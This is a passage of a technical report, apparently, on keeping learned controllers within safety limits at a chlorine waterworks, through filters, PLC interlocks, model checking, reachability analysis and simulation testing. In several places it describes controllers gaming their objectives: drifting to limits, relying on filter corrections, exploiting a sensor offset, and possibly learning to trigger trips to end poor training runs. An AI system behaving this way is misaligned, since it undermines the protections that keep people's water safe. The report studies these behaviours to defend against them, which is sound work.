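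Many filters respond by softening the constraint. They allow a violation ε but charge for it:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² + λ₁ε + λ₂ε² subject to g(x, u) ≤ ε and ε ≥ 0

This resembles the penalties that developers use in training. But Schoellig and colleagues note that, for convex problems, a large enough λ₁ gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever a permitted action exists. The filter then allows a violation only when there is no alternative.

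It is easy to set λ₁ too low. In the first step of the chlorine example, with λ₂ at zero, λ₁ has to be at least 2.5 for the filter to raise the dose from 1.5 to the required 1.75. With λ₁ at 1, the filter would raise the dose only to 1.60, although 1.75 was available. If the learned controller had proposed no chlorine, λ₁ would have to be at least 17.5. Designers should therefore choose λ₁ for the worst proposal and the worst state, and test it with both.

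Both Ledesma and Frauenknecht et al. soften the constraints so that their filters always return an answer. At a waterworks, the filter should also flag any answer for which ε is above zero. It can then send the best dose it has found while the PLC raises an alarm and hands control to the fallback. If the dosing line is blocked, the fallback cannot hold the residual either, and the operator has a few minutes to prepare for a stoppage before the interlock closes the outlet.

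### When the calculation runs late

A correct answer is useless if it arrives after the plant needed it. The studies differ greatly in how much time they had and how much they used:

| Filter | Time between actions | Time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter on the motor, solved in advance | 150 microseconds | At most 28.04 microseconds |
| Barrier filter on the simulated pendulums | 0.1 seconds | 0.0034 seconds on average |
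| Microgrid filter | 1 minute | Under 0.05 seconds |
| Projection in the multi-energy study | 15 minutes | Up to 6.4 seconds, including the simulation |

Only the motor's figure is a true upper bound, because the filter looks up its answer in a table of known size. The others are measurements, and a solver can take much longer on a new problem. In the multi-energy study, the projection step took 0.23 seconds on average with an untrained controller, but the slowest projection took nearly 28 times as long. The published version of the method that repeatedly requests another action from the controller doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a designer would have to add a limit.

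The filter is rarely too slow for a waterworks that changes its dose every ten minutes, but its software can still crash or hang, so the PLC should enforce the deadline. If no filtered dose arrives in time, the PLC must not apply the learned controller's unfiltered proposal, because the filter may well have rejected it.

A predictive filter can store its whole backup plan in the PLC at every step. If the next calculation fails, the PLC applies the next dose in that plan, which the filter has already checked. The plan becomes less reliable with each step because it does not use new measurements, so the PLC should switch to the fallback controller after one or two missed deadlines.

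Filters without a stored plan often repeat the last accepted setpoint, as Rosenthal's does. At the chlorine works, that would act like the frozen setpoint in the hazard study, which became too low after a storm. The fallback controller is better there because it still reads the analyser and can raise the dose.

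## How learning behaves when it meets a limit

A safety filter corrects one action at a time, but training adapts a controller over thousands of actions to the limits it meets. A developer who ignores this can end up with a controller that constantly relies on the plant's protections.

### Why savings push a controller towards its limits

If the controller's objective counts only the cost of chlorine, its best policy is to hold the residual at the lowest value allowed. At the chlorine works, lowering the residual from the target of 1.0 mg/L to the filter's minimum of 0.90 mg/L would save 50 grams of chlorine an hour at full flow, or 1.2 kilograms a day.

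That small saving uses up more than half of the margin above the interlock's trip point of 0.82 mg/L. Suppose the outlet readings follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.04 mg/L. With the residual centred on 1.0 mg/L, the trip point is 4.5 standard deviations away, and an analyser that takes a reading every five minutes would read below it about once in three years. Lowering the centre to 0.90 leaves the trip point only two standard deviations away, and six or seven readings a day would fall below it. Low readings tend to come in runs, so they would cause fewer separate trips, but a town could not put up with even one a week.

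More trips also mean more chances for the interlock to fail. If the reliability calculation assumed underdosing once a year, but a controller running near the limit causes it ten times a year, the interlock must fail no more than once in a thousand demands, instead of once in a hundred, to keep the risk the same.

A controller running at a limit also depends heavily on the sensor it uses to locate that limit. If the control analyser reads 0.10 mg/L too high, a controller aiming for 1.0 mg/L delivers 0.90, which is still safe, but one aiming for 0.90 delivers 0.80, and the interlock's separate analysers stop the town's supply.

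*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of learned cooling control in which the chilled water had an upper limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C), measured by a master sensor on the shared pipe. The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the master sensor, so when a chiller was set to 45 °F, the master sensor measured its water at 43 °F. The controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the master reading exactly to its limit. The researchers count this as an improvement, which it was if the master sensor was right, but if the chillers' sensors were right, the water was 2 °F too warm. The controller's data could not show which sensors were right.

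Chemical reactors can also be most profitable when run close to a limit. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, simulated a reactor that had to stay between 345 and 355 K. They calculated that the most profitable steady temperature was 354.98 K, only 0.02 K below the upper limit, although the feed temperature could vary by up to 2 K.

Their trained controllers nevertheless settled far from that point, probably because the reward included a penalty for leaving the safe region. The controller trained on economics scored about a sixth lower on the study's measure of economic performance than a reactor held at the optimum would have. Another controller, also rewarded for staying between 348 and 352 K, scored slightly higher than the first. Drift towards a limit therefore depends on the objective the developer sets, and a preferred zone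 away from the limit may reduce economic performance only slightly.

### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

A developer can include the filter in training or add it later, at the plant. If the filter is added later, the controller hasn't learned how the plant responds when the filter changes its actions. It may repeatedly propose a forbidden action and be corrected, which makes the output swing back and forth, a problem engineers call chattering.

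When the filter runs during training, the learner effectively trains on the plant and filter combined. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that a learner trained this way can still reach the best policy that meets the constraints. In practice, a filter that forbids safe actions will still reduce performance, because the learner can only find the best policy among those the filter allows.

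In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared the two approaches on a small drone. The test is unusually direct, although a drone is not much like a waterworks. The drone had to follow a figure of eight that went slightly outside its permitted space. Some controllers trained without a filter, and some of these were penalised for breaking limits. For the others, the researchers filtered every training action, penalised the controller whenever the filter corrected it, and began each training flight from a state the filter could keep safe.

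The simulated results are below. The highest possible score was 250, and β and α are the weights of the two penalties.

| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter | Abruptness of control, with filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violations penalised (β = 0.1) | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
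| Filter, corrections penalised (α = 0.1) | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Filter, corrections penalised (α = 1) | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Filter, corrections penalised (α = 10) | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Filter, corrections penalised (α = 100) | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

The best scores of the two approaches, 214 and 210, differ by much less than the standard deviation of about 14. On the real drone, training with the filter raised the score by 20 per cent over training with no filter or penalty, but by only 1.5 per cent over training with a strong penalty for violations, so a sensible penalty gave most of the improvement.

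The big difference was during training. A controller that breaks limits on two-thirds of its training steps can train only in a simulator. For operators who want a controller to keep learning in service, this is the strongest reason to put the filter in the loop.

### Recording the proposed or the corrected action

When the filter changes an action, the developer has to decide which version the learning algorithm records.

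In the chlorine example from the previous section, the residual was 1.00 mg/L, the controller proposed a dose of 1.5 mg/L, and the filter raised it to 1.75. If the filter's assumed chlorine demand was right, the next residual would be 0.95. Recording the proposed dose gives "1.5 led to 0.95", which is true only of the plant with its filter. Every proposal from zero to 1.75 would produce the same dose and result, so the data provide no basis for preferring 1.5 over no chlorine.

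If the developer records the corrected dose, the data show that 1.75 led to 0.95. This describes the plant itself, so it stays true if engineers later change the filter. But the learner gets no record that the filter rejected 1.5, and may keep estimating that 1.5 would be cheap and acceptable.

The learning algorithm may determine whether the developer records the action the controller proposed or the one applied after the safety limit. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say the developer must record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions chosen by something else, so they can use either. For these, the plant's log should contain both, because engineers will want to know what the controller proposed and what the pump did.

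### Penalties for corrections, and controllers that need them

A penalty for corrections gives the learner a reason to propose safe actions itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by subtracting a term that grows with the square of the correction:

reward = ordinary reward − α × (proposed action − corrected action)²

In the chlorine example, the penalty is 0.0625α for proposing 1.5 and 3.06α, or 49 times as much, for proposing no chlorine. In principle even a tiny α is enough, since all these proposals lead to the same dose and the penalty only has to break the tie.

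Choosing α is harder in practice. A learner that explores tries doses around its preferred one, so if it prefers the filter's minimum dose, about half its trials will need correction. A large α therefore moves its preferred dose above that minimum. The extra margin may be welcome at a waterworks, but it reduces the savings. In the drone study, the score fell from 214 to 202 when α rose from 1 to 100.

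A weak penalty has a less visible drawback. With the penalty weight α at 1, the drone controller scored 214 with its filter and 31 without it, because it had come to depend on corrections as part of normal flight. With α at 10, the average score was the same with or without the filter, but results without it varied widely. Controllers from every training method broke limits once the researchers removed the filter.

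If a learned controller depends on its safety filter, the plant should never run it with the filter off, even briefly for maintenance. The fallback controller has to take over instead. This dependence also makes the intervention count harder to interpret. If a controller normally needs fifty corrections a day, staff may not notice when ten of them are due to a fouled sensor. If it normally needs one a week, a sudden rise is a useful warning.

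A learned controller can need fewer corrections from its safety filter as training goes on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), which uses a drifting vehicle, the filter made large corrections early in training and few by the end. *FAITH* (2026) leaves safety out of the task reward and relies on training through the filter to adapt the policy, which avoids balancing safety against savings in one formula. Its filter is also learned, however, so a plant would have to freeze it before use.

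The outlet interlock should not become part of normal operation in the same way. If the simulator just restarts after each trip, the controller may learn to cause trips to end runs that are going badly. The developer should set a training penalty that reflects all the consequences of a trip, including the hours without supply.

### The cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane

The 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the cooling company Trane, gives the most detailed public account of a learned controller working under many limits in real buildings. They adapted Google's data-centre controller to the chiller plants of two sites, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other serving a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

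Every five minutes, the controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 actions, such as water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps, to reduce energy use. The researchers worked with Trane and the facility managers to write 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on future measurements.

The 59 action constraints were comparatively simple to enforce. At each step, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of actions that all met the constraints and chose one of them, which guaranteed that its choice was within the limits.

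To enforce limits on future readings, the controller used ten neural networks, retrained daily, to predict the highest or lowest value that each reading would reach in the next 15 minutes. It rejected an action if the networks' average prediction plus one standard deviation of their predictions was over the limit. This margin is thin because, even if that standard deviation matched the true error perfectly and the errors followed a normal curve, an action right at the edge would break the limit about one time in six.

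The researchers considered penalizing violations of these limits, since managers accepted small ones, but found it very hard to get managers to specify the penalty values. They could not guarantee that the limits would be met, because weather and building use also affected the readings. They settled for a controller that would meet the limits if its predictions were correct, and made manual adjustments when it failed to meet them.

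Fifteen minutes was also too short for some decisions. Chillers were not supposed to switch on or off more than once in two hours, so the researchers stopped using the learned model to choose how many chillers ran and used written rules instead. The delay in the contact tank would cause the same problem at the chlorine works.

All these checks ran in the learned controller's own software. Two protections were outside it. The building management system could check and change an action before passing it to the equipment, and the existing rule-based controller took back control automatically if a violation exceeded a tolerance or the learned controller produced no action. A person then had to flip a switch to bring the learned controller back.

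Each trial lasted three months, with the two controllers running on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy than the existing one at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, even though Trane had tuned the existing controller beforehand. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little capacity to spare. The trials ran between seasons, so the savings over a full summer might have been lower.

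The learned controller met the limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the existing controller did. The existing controller also broke some of them, which makes the written limits hard to treat as the definition of safe operation. Luo and colleagues concluded that some limits were too tight and worked with Trane to relax them.

That was reasonable for cooling, where most of the limits protected comfort and equipment. A waterworks that finds its old controller breaking a written limit should first work out whether the controller or the limit is wrong. If the limit is the CT bound, the plant has been supplying inadequately disinfected water.

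Research on training with filters has continued, but neither the 2024 drone study nor the 2026 work on chlorination controllers repeated these trials in other buildings, so the figures of 9 and 13 per cent still come from two sites. Luo and colleagues had started to develop simulations of cooling plants so that they could check changes before live use.

### When the limits contradict each other

In the cooling trials, the software sometimes found that no combination of actions met all the constraints. The researchers then had to work out which constraints conflicted and ask the managers which ones they really needed.

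The managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. Some limits were also complicated. One upper temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the managers, which could change over time.

A conflict between limits can stay hidden for months. Suppose the chlorine works caps the dose at 1.6 mg/L to reduce by-products, and the filter must hold the residual at 0.90 mg/L. A dose can meet both limits as long as the water consumes no more than 0.7 mg/L of chlorine, and it normally consumes 0.3. After a storm, consumption rises to 0.8 mg/L, so holding the residual takes a dose of 1.7 mg/L, and every possible dose breaks one of the limits.

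Two safety limits can conflict, leaving the controller no permitted action. Engineers can calculate the conditions in which this happens and check the plant's records for how often they occur. They should also decide beforehand which limit gives way. If a minimum disinfection requirement conflicts with a cap on disinfection by-products, it would be the cap, since by-product rules use annual averages while pathogens can make people ill after one day of poor disinfection. If nobody sets the order, the software may choose the numerically smaller violation even when it is the more harmful one.

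### Margins tuned by simulation

Some researchers build limits into the learner instead of correcting its actions. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, use back-offs, which are safety margins that make the limit stricter during training and operation:

predicted worst value + back-off ≤ limit

For each action, a neural network predicts the worst value that would follow at any later time in the batch. The researchers then simulate many batches with random variations, measure the share that break a limit, and adjust the back-offs until that share matches a chosen target.

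They tested this on two simulated batch processes. In the first, algae produced a blue pigment, with limits on nitrate and on the ratio of pigment to algae. The second was a chemical reactor with limits on temperature and volume. Bo and colleagues instead used a control invariant set to train on their reactor. They started every training run inside the set, penalised actions that would leave it and returned the simulation to its previous state after each such action.

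| Process and method | Runs that broke a limit, without the method | With the method | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algae, back-offs (Pan and colleagues) | 82% | 1% | 2% less |
| Batch reactor, back-offs (Pan and colleagues) | 44% | 9% | 22% less |
| Continuous reactor, invariant set in training (Bo and colleagues) | 34.3% | 8.4% | Not compared |

For Bo and colleagues, breaking a limit means leaving the invariant set, after which no action can keep the reactor within its limits.

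Back-offs worked well for the algae, with little loss of output. The results were worse for the batch reactor, which lost over a fifth of its output and still broke a limit in one batch in eleven. Pan and colleagues had aimed for a violation rate of 10 per cent there because the problem was harder. They also report that conventional predictive control broke limits in 53 and 66 per cent of the batches, but the version they tested had no safety margin, so a plant that already allows for uncertainty would do better.

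The figures for the continuous reactor are averages over 20 training attempts, whose failure rates ranged from 0.02 to 13.9 per cent. An engineer who tested only one good attempt would greatly underestimate how often the method fails. Five times as much training reduced the average only to 4.8 per cent.

Bo and colleagues then added a supervisor that checked each action online. If an action would lead outside the set, the supervisor immediately retrained the policy, and if that did not help in time, it took a safe action from a stored table. This cut the failure rate from several per cent to zero. All 10,000 test runs stayed inside the set, including in a second test with random disturbances. The supervisor allowed for the worst disturbance, and when the researchers made it ignore disturbances, 28 runs in 10,000 failed.

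### Limits treated as objectives

*Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes evolved controllers that dose chlorine in a simulated pipe network and treat the bounds of 0.2 to 0.4 mg/L as only one objective among several. Both columns of results show scores, not percentages of time, and lower scores are better.

| Controller | Bound violations | Infection risk |
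|---|---|---|
| Constant injection at 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 5.160 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.114 | 5.160 |
| Evolved controller | 0.463 | 3.627 |
| Constant injection at 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 3.612 |

The standard method had ended up injecting almost nothing, which kept violations low but left the infection risk high. The evolved controller matched the infection risk of heavy constant injection with about 45 per cent fewer violations, but its violation score was four times that of injecting almost nothing. The search did not optimise infection risk directly, because contamination occurred at random.

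Cognizant, the company behind part of the work, describes strategies in *Smarter Chlorination* (2026) that "maintained safe chlorine levels". The table does not support that claim if "safe" means within the bounds. The upper bound of 0.4 mg/L is far below the US maximum of 4.0 mg/L, so exceeding it need not be dangerous, but falling below 0.2 mg/L could be. A water company would need to know how often and for how long each bound was broken. The comparison also covers only one simulated three-day scenario.

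The order in which the researchers introduced the objectives also affected the results. Starting with bounds and cost cut the violation score to 0.154 but raised the infection risk to 5.14. Such results are useful to a planner choosing between policies, but none of them amounts to a limit.

The same problem arises in learned aeration control at a sewage works, where the penalty competes with the cost of electricity. The controller saves electricity by blowing less air, and the developer might penalise it for ammonia above the limit. Suppose lowering ammonia by 1 mg/L for an hour takes 40 kilowatt-hours, and the penalty is €7 for each hour at 1 mg/L over the limit. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs €6, so complying is cheaper. At 20 cents it costs €8, and the optimal policy is to exceed the limit whenever electricity is that expensive. A penalty that worked in every test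 at last year's prices may therefore fail this year. The running ammonia budget described earlier does not depend on the price of electricity.

### Where soft limits are good enough

Soft limits have several advantages. They ensure that a filter can always return an action. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' experiments, softened constraints also improved the simulation results and made the real flights possible, although the simulated controller broke limits on about 0.2 per cent of training steps. Soft limits let a controller move away from a boundary gradually, whereas hard limits can cause abrupt corrections. Softening also suits limits that nobody can guarantee, such as those on a building's temperature in a heatwave.

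They are good enough where harm grows gradually as a violation gets larger or lasts longer, and the plant has time to recover. The limit on monthly average ammonia is one example, provided a separate ceiling protects the river from short peaks. Other examples are the chlorine works' target of 1.0 mg/L, the comfort limits in the cooling trials and the goal of an even chlorine level across a pipe network.

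Where the hazard analysis classed a limit as absolute, a soft limit can only reduce how often the hard one has to act. In Pan and colleagues' batch reactor, 41 per cent of batches exceeded the safety limit on temperature without back-offs, and 9 per cent did with them. If a plant ran 100 batches a year at those rates, with a separate temperature trip that failed once in a hundred demands, the back-offs would cut the expected number of unprotected overheatings from 0.41 a year to 0.09, or about one in eleven years. If the company tolerates one in a thousand years, as the chlorine works does for its own hazard, no more than one batch in a thousand may reach the trip. The developer would have to widen the back-offs much further and accept the loss of output, or the plant would need a more reliable trip.

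## Testing the limits before start-up

The hard limits around a controller have to work the first time it requests a dangerous dose, however the developer trained it. Before start-up, the engineers at the chlorine works have to show that the interlock's logic is correct and that the interlock acts in time whatever the controller requests. A few hundred tests are good evidence that a valve works but weak evidence that a program with billions of possible inputs does, so the engineers need several methods.

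### The cause-and-effect table

Engineers often specify an interlock in a cause-and-effect table, which lists conditions in the rows and actions in the columns. IEC 61511's guidance recommends this format, according to Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*. Part of the table for the chlorine works might look like this:

| Condition | Close outlet and stop supply pumps | Stop inlet flow | Cut power to hypochlorite pump | Switch to fallback controller |
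|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three outlet analysers are below 0.82 mg/L or invalid for one minute | Yes | Yes | Yes | On restart |
| No water is flowing | No | No | Yes | No |
| The learned controller's counter stops | No | No | No | Yes |
| An input to the learned controller is invalid | No | No | No | Yes |

Operators can read such a table without knowing any programming, and testers can work through it row by row. But the table can't show how a response depends on earlier events. A tripped interlock stays tripped until somebody resets it, so the specification also has to state what happens if they press reset while the chlorine is still low.

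### An error that ordinary tests could miss

A PLC repeats a short cycle many times a second. It reads its inputs, runs the program from top to bottom and sends the results to the valves and pumps. Suppose a programmer writes the outlet logic like this:

```
IF low_60s THEN close_outlet := TRUE;  END_IF;
IF reset   THEN close_outlet := FALSE; END_IF;
```

Here `low_60s` is true when at least two analysers have been low or invalid for 60 seconds. A tester lowers the chlorine signals and sees the valve close, then restores them, presses reset and sees it open. Both tests pass, but if the reset button sticks in the pressed position, the second line cancels the first in every cycle and the interlock cannot close the valve.

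Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give a similar example, in which one requirement turns an output on, another turns it off, and nobody has stated which has priority. The output again follows whichever line comes later in the program.

Model checking can find this error because it covers every combination of inputs the program could receive, over many cycles. The engineer writes a property such as:

at the end of every cycle, if low_60s is true, close_outlet is true

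The tool either proves the property or returns a counterexample. Here, the counterexample has `low_60s` and `reset` both true. Changing the second condition to `reset AND NOT low_60s` fixes the program. If the learned controller's output is one of the program's inputs, the tool checks every value it could take, so the proof covers any request the controller could send.

### What model checking has achieved

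*PLCverif* (2022) describes a tool that CERN, the particle physics laboratory, developed in 2019 to translate PLC programs automatically into mathematical models. In *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2022) used it on the system that protects people from the beam in one of CERN's accelerators. One function had about 5 × 10⁵⁵⁵ possible combinations of inputs and settings, and the tool proved all 16 of its properties in 41 seconds. This is possible because model checkers analyze whole sets of combinations at once.

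In another function, the tool took 147 seconds to find an error in the conditions for releasing an access key, and the engineers corrected the program before commissioning. Another check failed because a formula in the documentation left out a variable. Some functions were too large to check, but an interlock with three analysers, a timer and a reset button is far smaller than any of those.

CERN has since checked a complete safety program for GSI, a particle accelerator centre in Germany. GSI wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and a separate CERN team checked it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that across CERN's projects, the most common discrepancy came from an incomplete requirement, and the program otherwise worked as its owners expected. A small waterworks could buy this kind of check as a service, and would probably learn as much about its specification as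 about its code.

The GSI program used some of the PLC manufacturer's own functions, whose code is secret. The team had to write a replacement for each one and compare it with the original in a simulator. One replacement took about 100 lines. A proof about such a program is reliable only if the replacements behave like the originals.

Model checking can also give false reassurance, because some tools check only a fixed number of cycles. If the PLC runs a cycle every 100 milliseconds, the interlock's one-minute timer needs 600 cycles to finish, so a check of the first 500 would never reach a trip. Other tools prove a property for all future cycles. *ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes one that uses k-induction, which shows that the property holds for the first k cycles and that whenever it holds for k cycles in a row, it also holds for the next.

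On programs with timers, their tool was 400 to 2,000 times faster than one of the unbounded checkers that PLCverif uses. They wrote the tool themselves, and the comparison covers only four programs, each in a safe and an unsafe version.

Dantas and colleagues also describe an earlier version of their tool that ignored timers. When it checked a traffic-light program, the orange light never came on, so the program passed because every safety property about that light was trivially true. If a tool ignored the chlorine interlock's timer, `low_60s` would never be true, and the property would hold even for a program that never closed the valve. Engineers can guard against this by using the tool to find a case in which the interlock trips.

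### Factory and site tests

A proof about the program doesn't cover the wiring, the analysers or the valve. In the factory acceptance test, the supplier connects the finished control panel to artificial signals, and the customer watches it carry out every row of the cause-and-effect table. For two-out-of-three voting, the testers should try all three pairs of analysers, because a wiring mistake may affect only one pair.

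The site acceptance test repeats the important cases with the installed equipment. At the chlorine works, the plant could send its water to waste while testers feed water with a known low chlorine concentration into the sample lines and time how long the outlet valve takes to close. They should add this water where the sample lines leave the main, so that the measured time includes the delay before it reaches the analysers.

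The trip point of 0.82 mg/L assumes a response within seven minutes. If the sample took three minutes to reach the analyser instead of one, the response would take nine minutes, and the trip point would have to rise to 0.86 mg/L. This is above the alert level of 0.85 mg/L, so the works would have to shorten the sample line or raise both the trip point and the alert level.

### Treating the controller as an adversary

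Even correct logic is useless if the chlorine can fall faster than the interlock responds. Reachability analysis is a way to check this without knowing what the controller will do. It starts from the states the plant may be in now and calculates every state it could be in at the next step:

next set = all values of f(x, u, d), for every x in the present set, u in U and d in D

The notation is the same as for the safety filters, with d added for disturbances such as a change in the water. The analyst repeats the calculation for later steps and checks whether any of the sets includes an unsafe state. Only U, the set of commands that the PLC will pass on, represents the learned controller. This is equivalent to assuming that an adversary always sends the most harmful command the PLC allows.

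Take the single-tank model from the barrier-filter example, which works in ten-minute steps. The residual starts at 1.0 mg/L, the PLC accepts any dose from 1.15 to 4.5 mg/L, and the water's chlorine demand can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 mg/L. Ignoring the rate limit on the setpoint, the possible residuals are:

| Time | Lowest possible residual | Highest possible residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1.00 mg/L | 1.00 mg/L |
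| 10 minutes | 0.87 mg/L | 1.64 mg/L |
| 20 minutes | 0.77 mg/L | 2.15 mg/L |
| 30 minutes | 0.68 mg/L | 2.56 mg/L |
| 40 minutes | 0.62 mg/L | 2.89 mg/L |

The residual can fall below 0.63 mg/L within 40 minutes, so the dose limits alone don't protect the town. The interlock must protect it, and will act in time if the residual cannot fall by more than 0.14 mg/L in seven minutes.

The rate limit on the setpoint makes this provable in the more realistic five-compartment model. At constant flow, the chlorine at the outlet is a weighted average of the chlorine that entered earlier, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, so it cannot fall faster than the chlorine at the inlet. The PLC lets the setpoint fall by at most 0.1 mg/L in five minutes. If it spreads the change evenly, that is 0.02 mg/L a minute, or 0.14 mg/L in seven minutes, which equals the allowance in the trip point.

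However, there is no margin left for changes in the water. If demand rises by 0.5 mg/L over an hour while the controller is cutting the dose, the residual can fall by 0.028 mg/L a minute. Allowing for analyser error, it could reach 0.57 mg/L by the time the valve closes. Halving the permitted rate for downward changes would reduce the worst-case fall to 0.018 mg/L a minute.

A sudden increase in flow is harder to handle. In this model, a jump from 100 to 500 cubic metres an hour makes any fall already under way five times as fast. The works can limit how quickly the flow rises. It can also limit the change in dose per cubic metre of water instead of per minute, which removes the effect for changes the controller makes. The rate limit doesn't apply to a failed pump, but the engineers allowed for that case when they set the trip point.

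These calculations use nothing from inside the learned controller, so they remain valid after retraining as long as the PLC limits stay the same. They do depend on the tank model and the assumed range of demand, which engineers have to support with a tracer test and plant records.

The drawback is excessive caution. The analysis assumes that the controller might cut the dose at the maximum rate during a storm, which a sensible controller would never do. As a result, the works must accept slower dose changes and a higher trip point.

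### Verifying the neural network itself

The alternative is to prove that this network behaves well, which could justify looser limits. A verification program takes a range of inputs, such as every flow between 100 and 500 cubic metres an hour, and calculates bounds on each layer's possible outputs. If the final bounds are too wide to prove the property, the program splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats the calculation for each.

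Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on a contest between seven such tools. Its networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
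| Image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The time limits for all the questions in a benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for a hundred questions of 3.6 minutes each. The sizes given are those of the networks in the contest, and the tools did not necessarily answer every question about them. The questions about the largest network covered only whether changes to the pixels of one image could alter its label.

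A chlorine controller with a dozen inputs could easily be smaller than many of these networks, so an engineer might well be able to prove that it never requests less than 1.15 mg/L. But a single line in the PLC enforces the same minimum for any network.

It is more useful, but much harder, to check whether the network keeps the water safe over several hours. The verifier has to follow the network and a model of the plant together through many steps, and any looseness in the bounds can build up from one step to the next. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls scalability "the central obstacle". It explains that the more precise tools cannot handle large networks, while those that can handle them lose too much precision. The paper's method applies techniques from the contest's leading tools to this combined problem and improves on earlier results, but the paper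 doesn't claim to have removed the obstacle.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that current verification methods can express only a limited range of properties. A proof about a network applies only to that network, so a plant that retrained its controller every week would need 52 new proofs a year. It would also have to decide what to do whenever the verifier ran out of time.

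If a plant already has a PLC, it makes sense to first prove that the limits hold for any controller output. Verifying the controller's neural network is worth attempting if those limits turn out too expensive and the policy will stay fixed for a long time.

### How much can clean simulations prove?

Suppose the engineers simulate the plant 2,995 times and the residual never leaves its permitted range. If each run has the same probability p of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance of no breach in n runs is:

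(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 per cent and n at 2,995, this is just under 5 per cent. If the true probability were 0.1 per cent or more, a perfect record would be that unlikely, so the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it is lower. For other values, they can solve for the number of runs:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is close to 3 ÷ p. If there is a single breach, the engineers would need about 4,740 runs in total, with no second breach, to support the same claim.

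A breach probability of 0.1 per cent a run may still be too high. If each run represents a day, that probability allows about one breach every two years and nine months. The company will tolerate only one every thousand years, so it would need 2,995 simulated years without a breach. A fast computer might be able to simulate that many years, but nobody could trust the simulator to be that accurate.

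The calculation also assumes that the runs represent the conditions the plant will meet. If a severe storm comes on one day in 2,000, there is a 22 per cent chance that none of 2,995 randomly chosen days includes one. Engineers should simulate storms deliberately and account for their real frequency afterwards. Thousands of runs with different random seeds don't solve the problem if they all use the same fortnight of weather.

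The 2,995 runs tested only one policy, so the count no longer applies once the controller learns further. Engineers can instead test the limits with deliberately bad controllers, including one trained to cause breaches. If even that controller can't cause a breach, the result is more likely to hold after retraining, although it isn't a proof like the reachability calculation.

### Errors in the simulator

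Many plants have no simulator, and building one from records is difficult. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do so for a filtration unit at a drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. The data covered more than two years and came from 480 sensor channels, recorded once a second. The neural-network models tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps, or roughly one or two minutes of operation. That is much less than the half hour or more that water takes to pass through the contact tank at the chlorine works.

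A simpler model's predictions were much more accurate over 30,000 steps, at least for the pressure on the filter membrane. The model found the most similar moments in the records and copied what had happened next. This suited the researchers, who wanted to choose settings for a learning algorithm. It is much less suitable for safety tests, because a model that copies the records cannot show how the plant would respond to an untried dose. The study also tested only predictions, with no controller acting on the plant.

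A simple model based on physical mixing is probably better for the contact tank. Engineers can check it with a tracer test and then vary its parameters to see whether the limits still hold.

### Standard simulated plants

A well-established option for sewage works is the Benchmark Simulation Model No. 1, from an International Water Association group. It simulates five biological reactors and a settling tank, and comes with two-week records of incoming sewage for dry, rainy and stormy weather. Benchmark Simulation Model No. 2 adds sludge treatment and runs for 609 days, which makes it better for testing annual averages and slow changes. Developers use these models to compare aeration controllers under identical conditions. They are good for finding bad designs, but three weather files are too few to support claims about rare events, and neither model covers chlorination of drinking water.

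*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a benchmark for chemical plants, also includes the protective systems. It simulates a reactor and distillation column with eight control loops, 22 alarms and eleven interlocks, six of which stop the plant. Agents based on large language models respond to faults by changing setpoints or starting spare pumps, but they cannot change or bypass an interlock.

Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. In one set of tests, an agent using GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, and the result depended on how the system checked its proposals:

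| Check on the agent's proposals | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Only that the command is valid | 9 |
| Review by the same language model | 11 |
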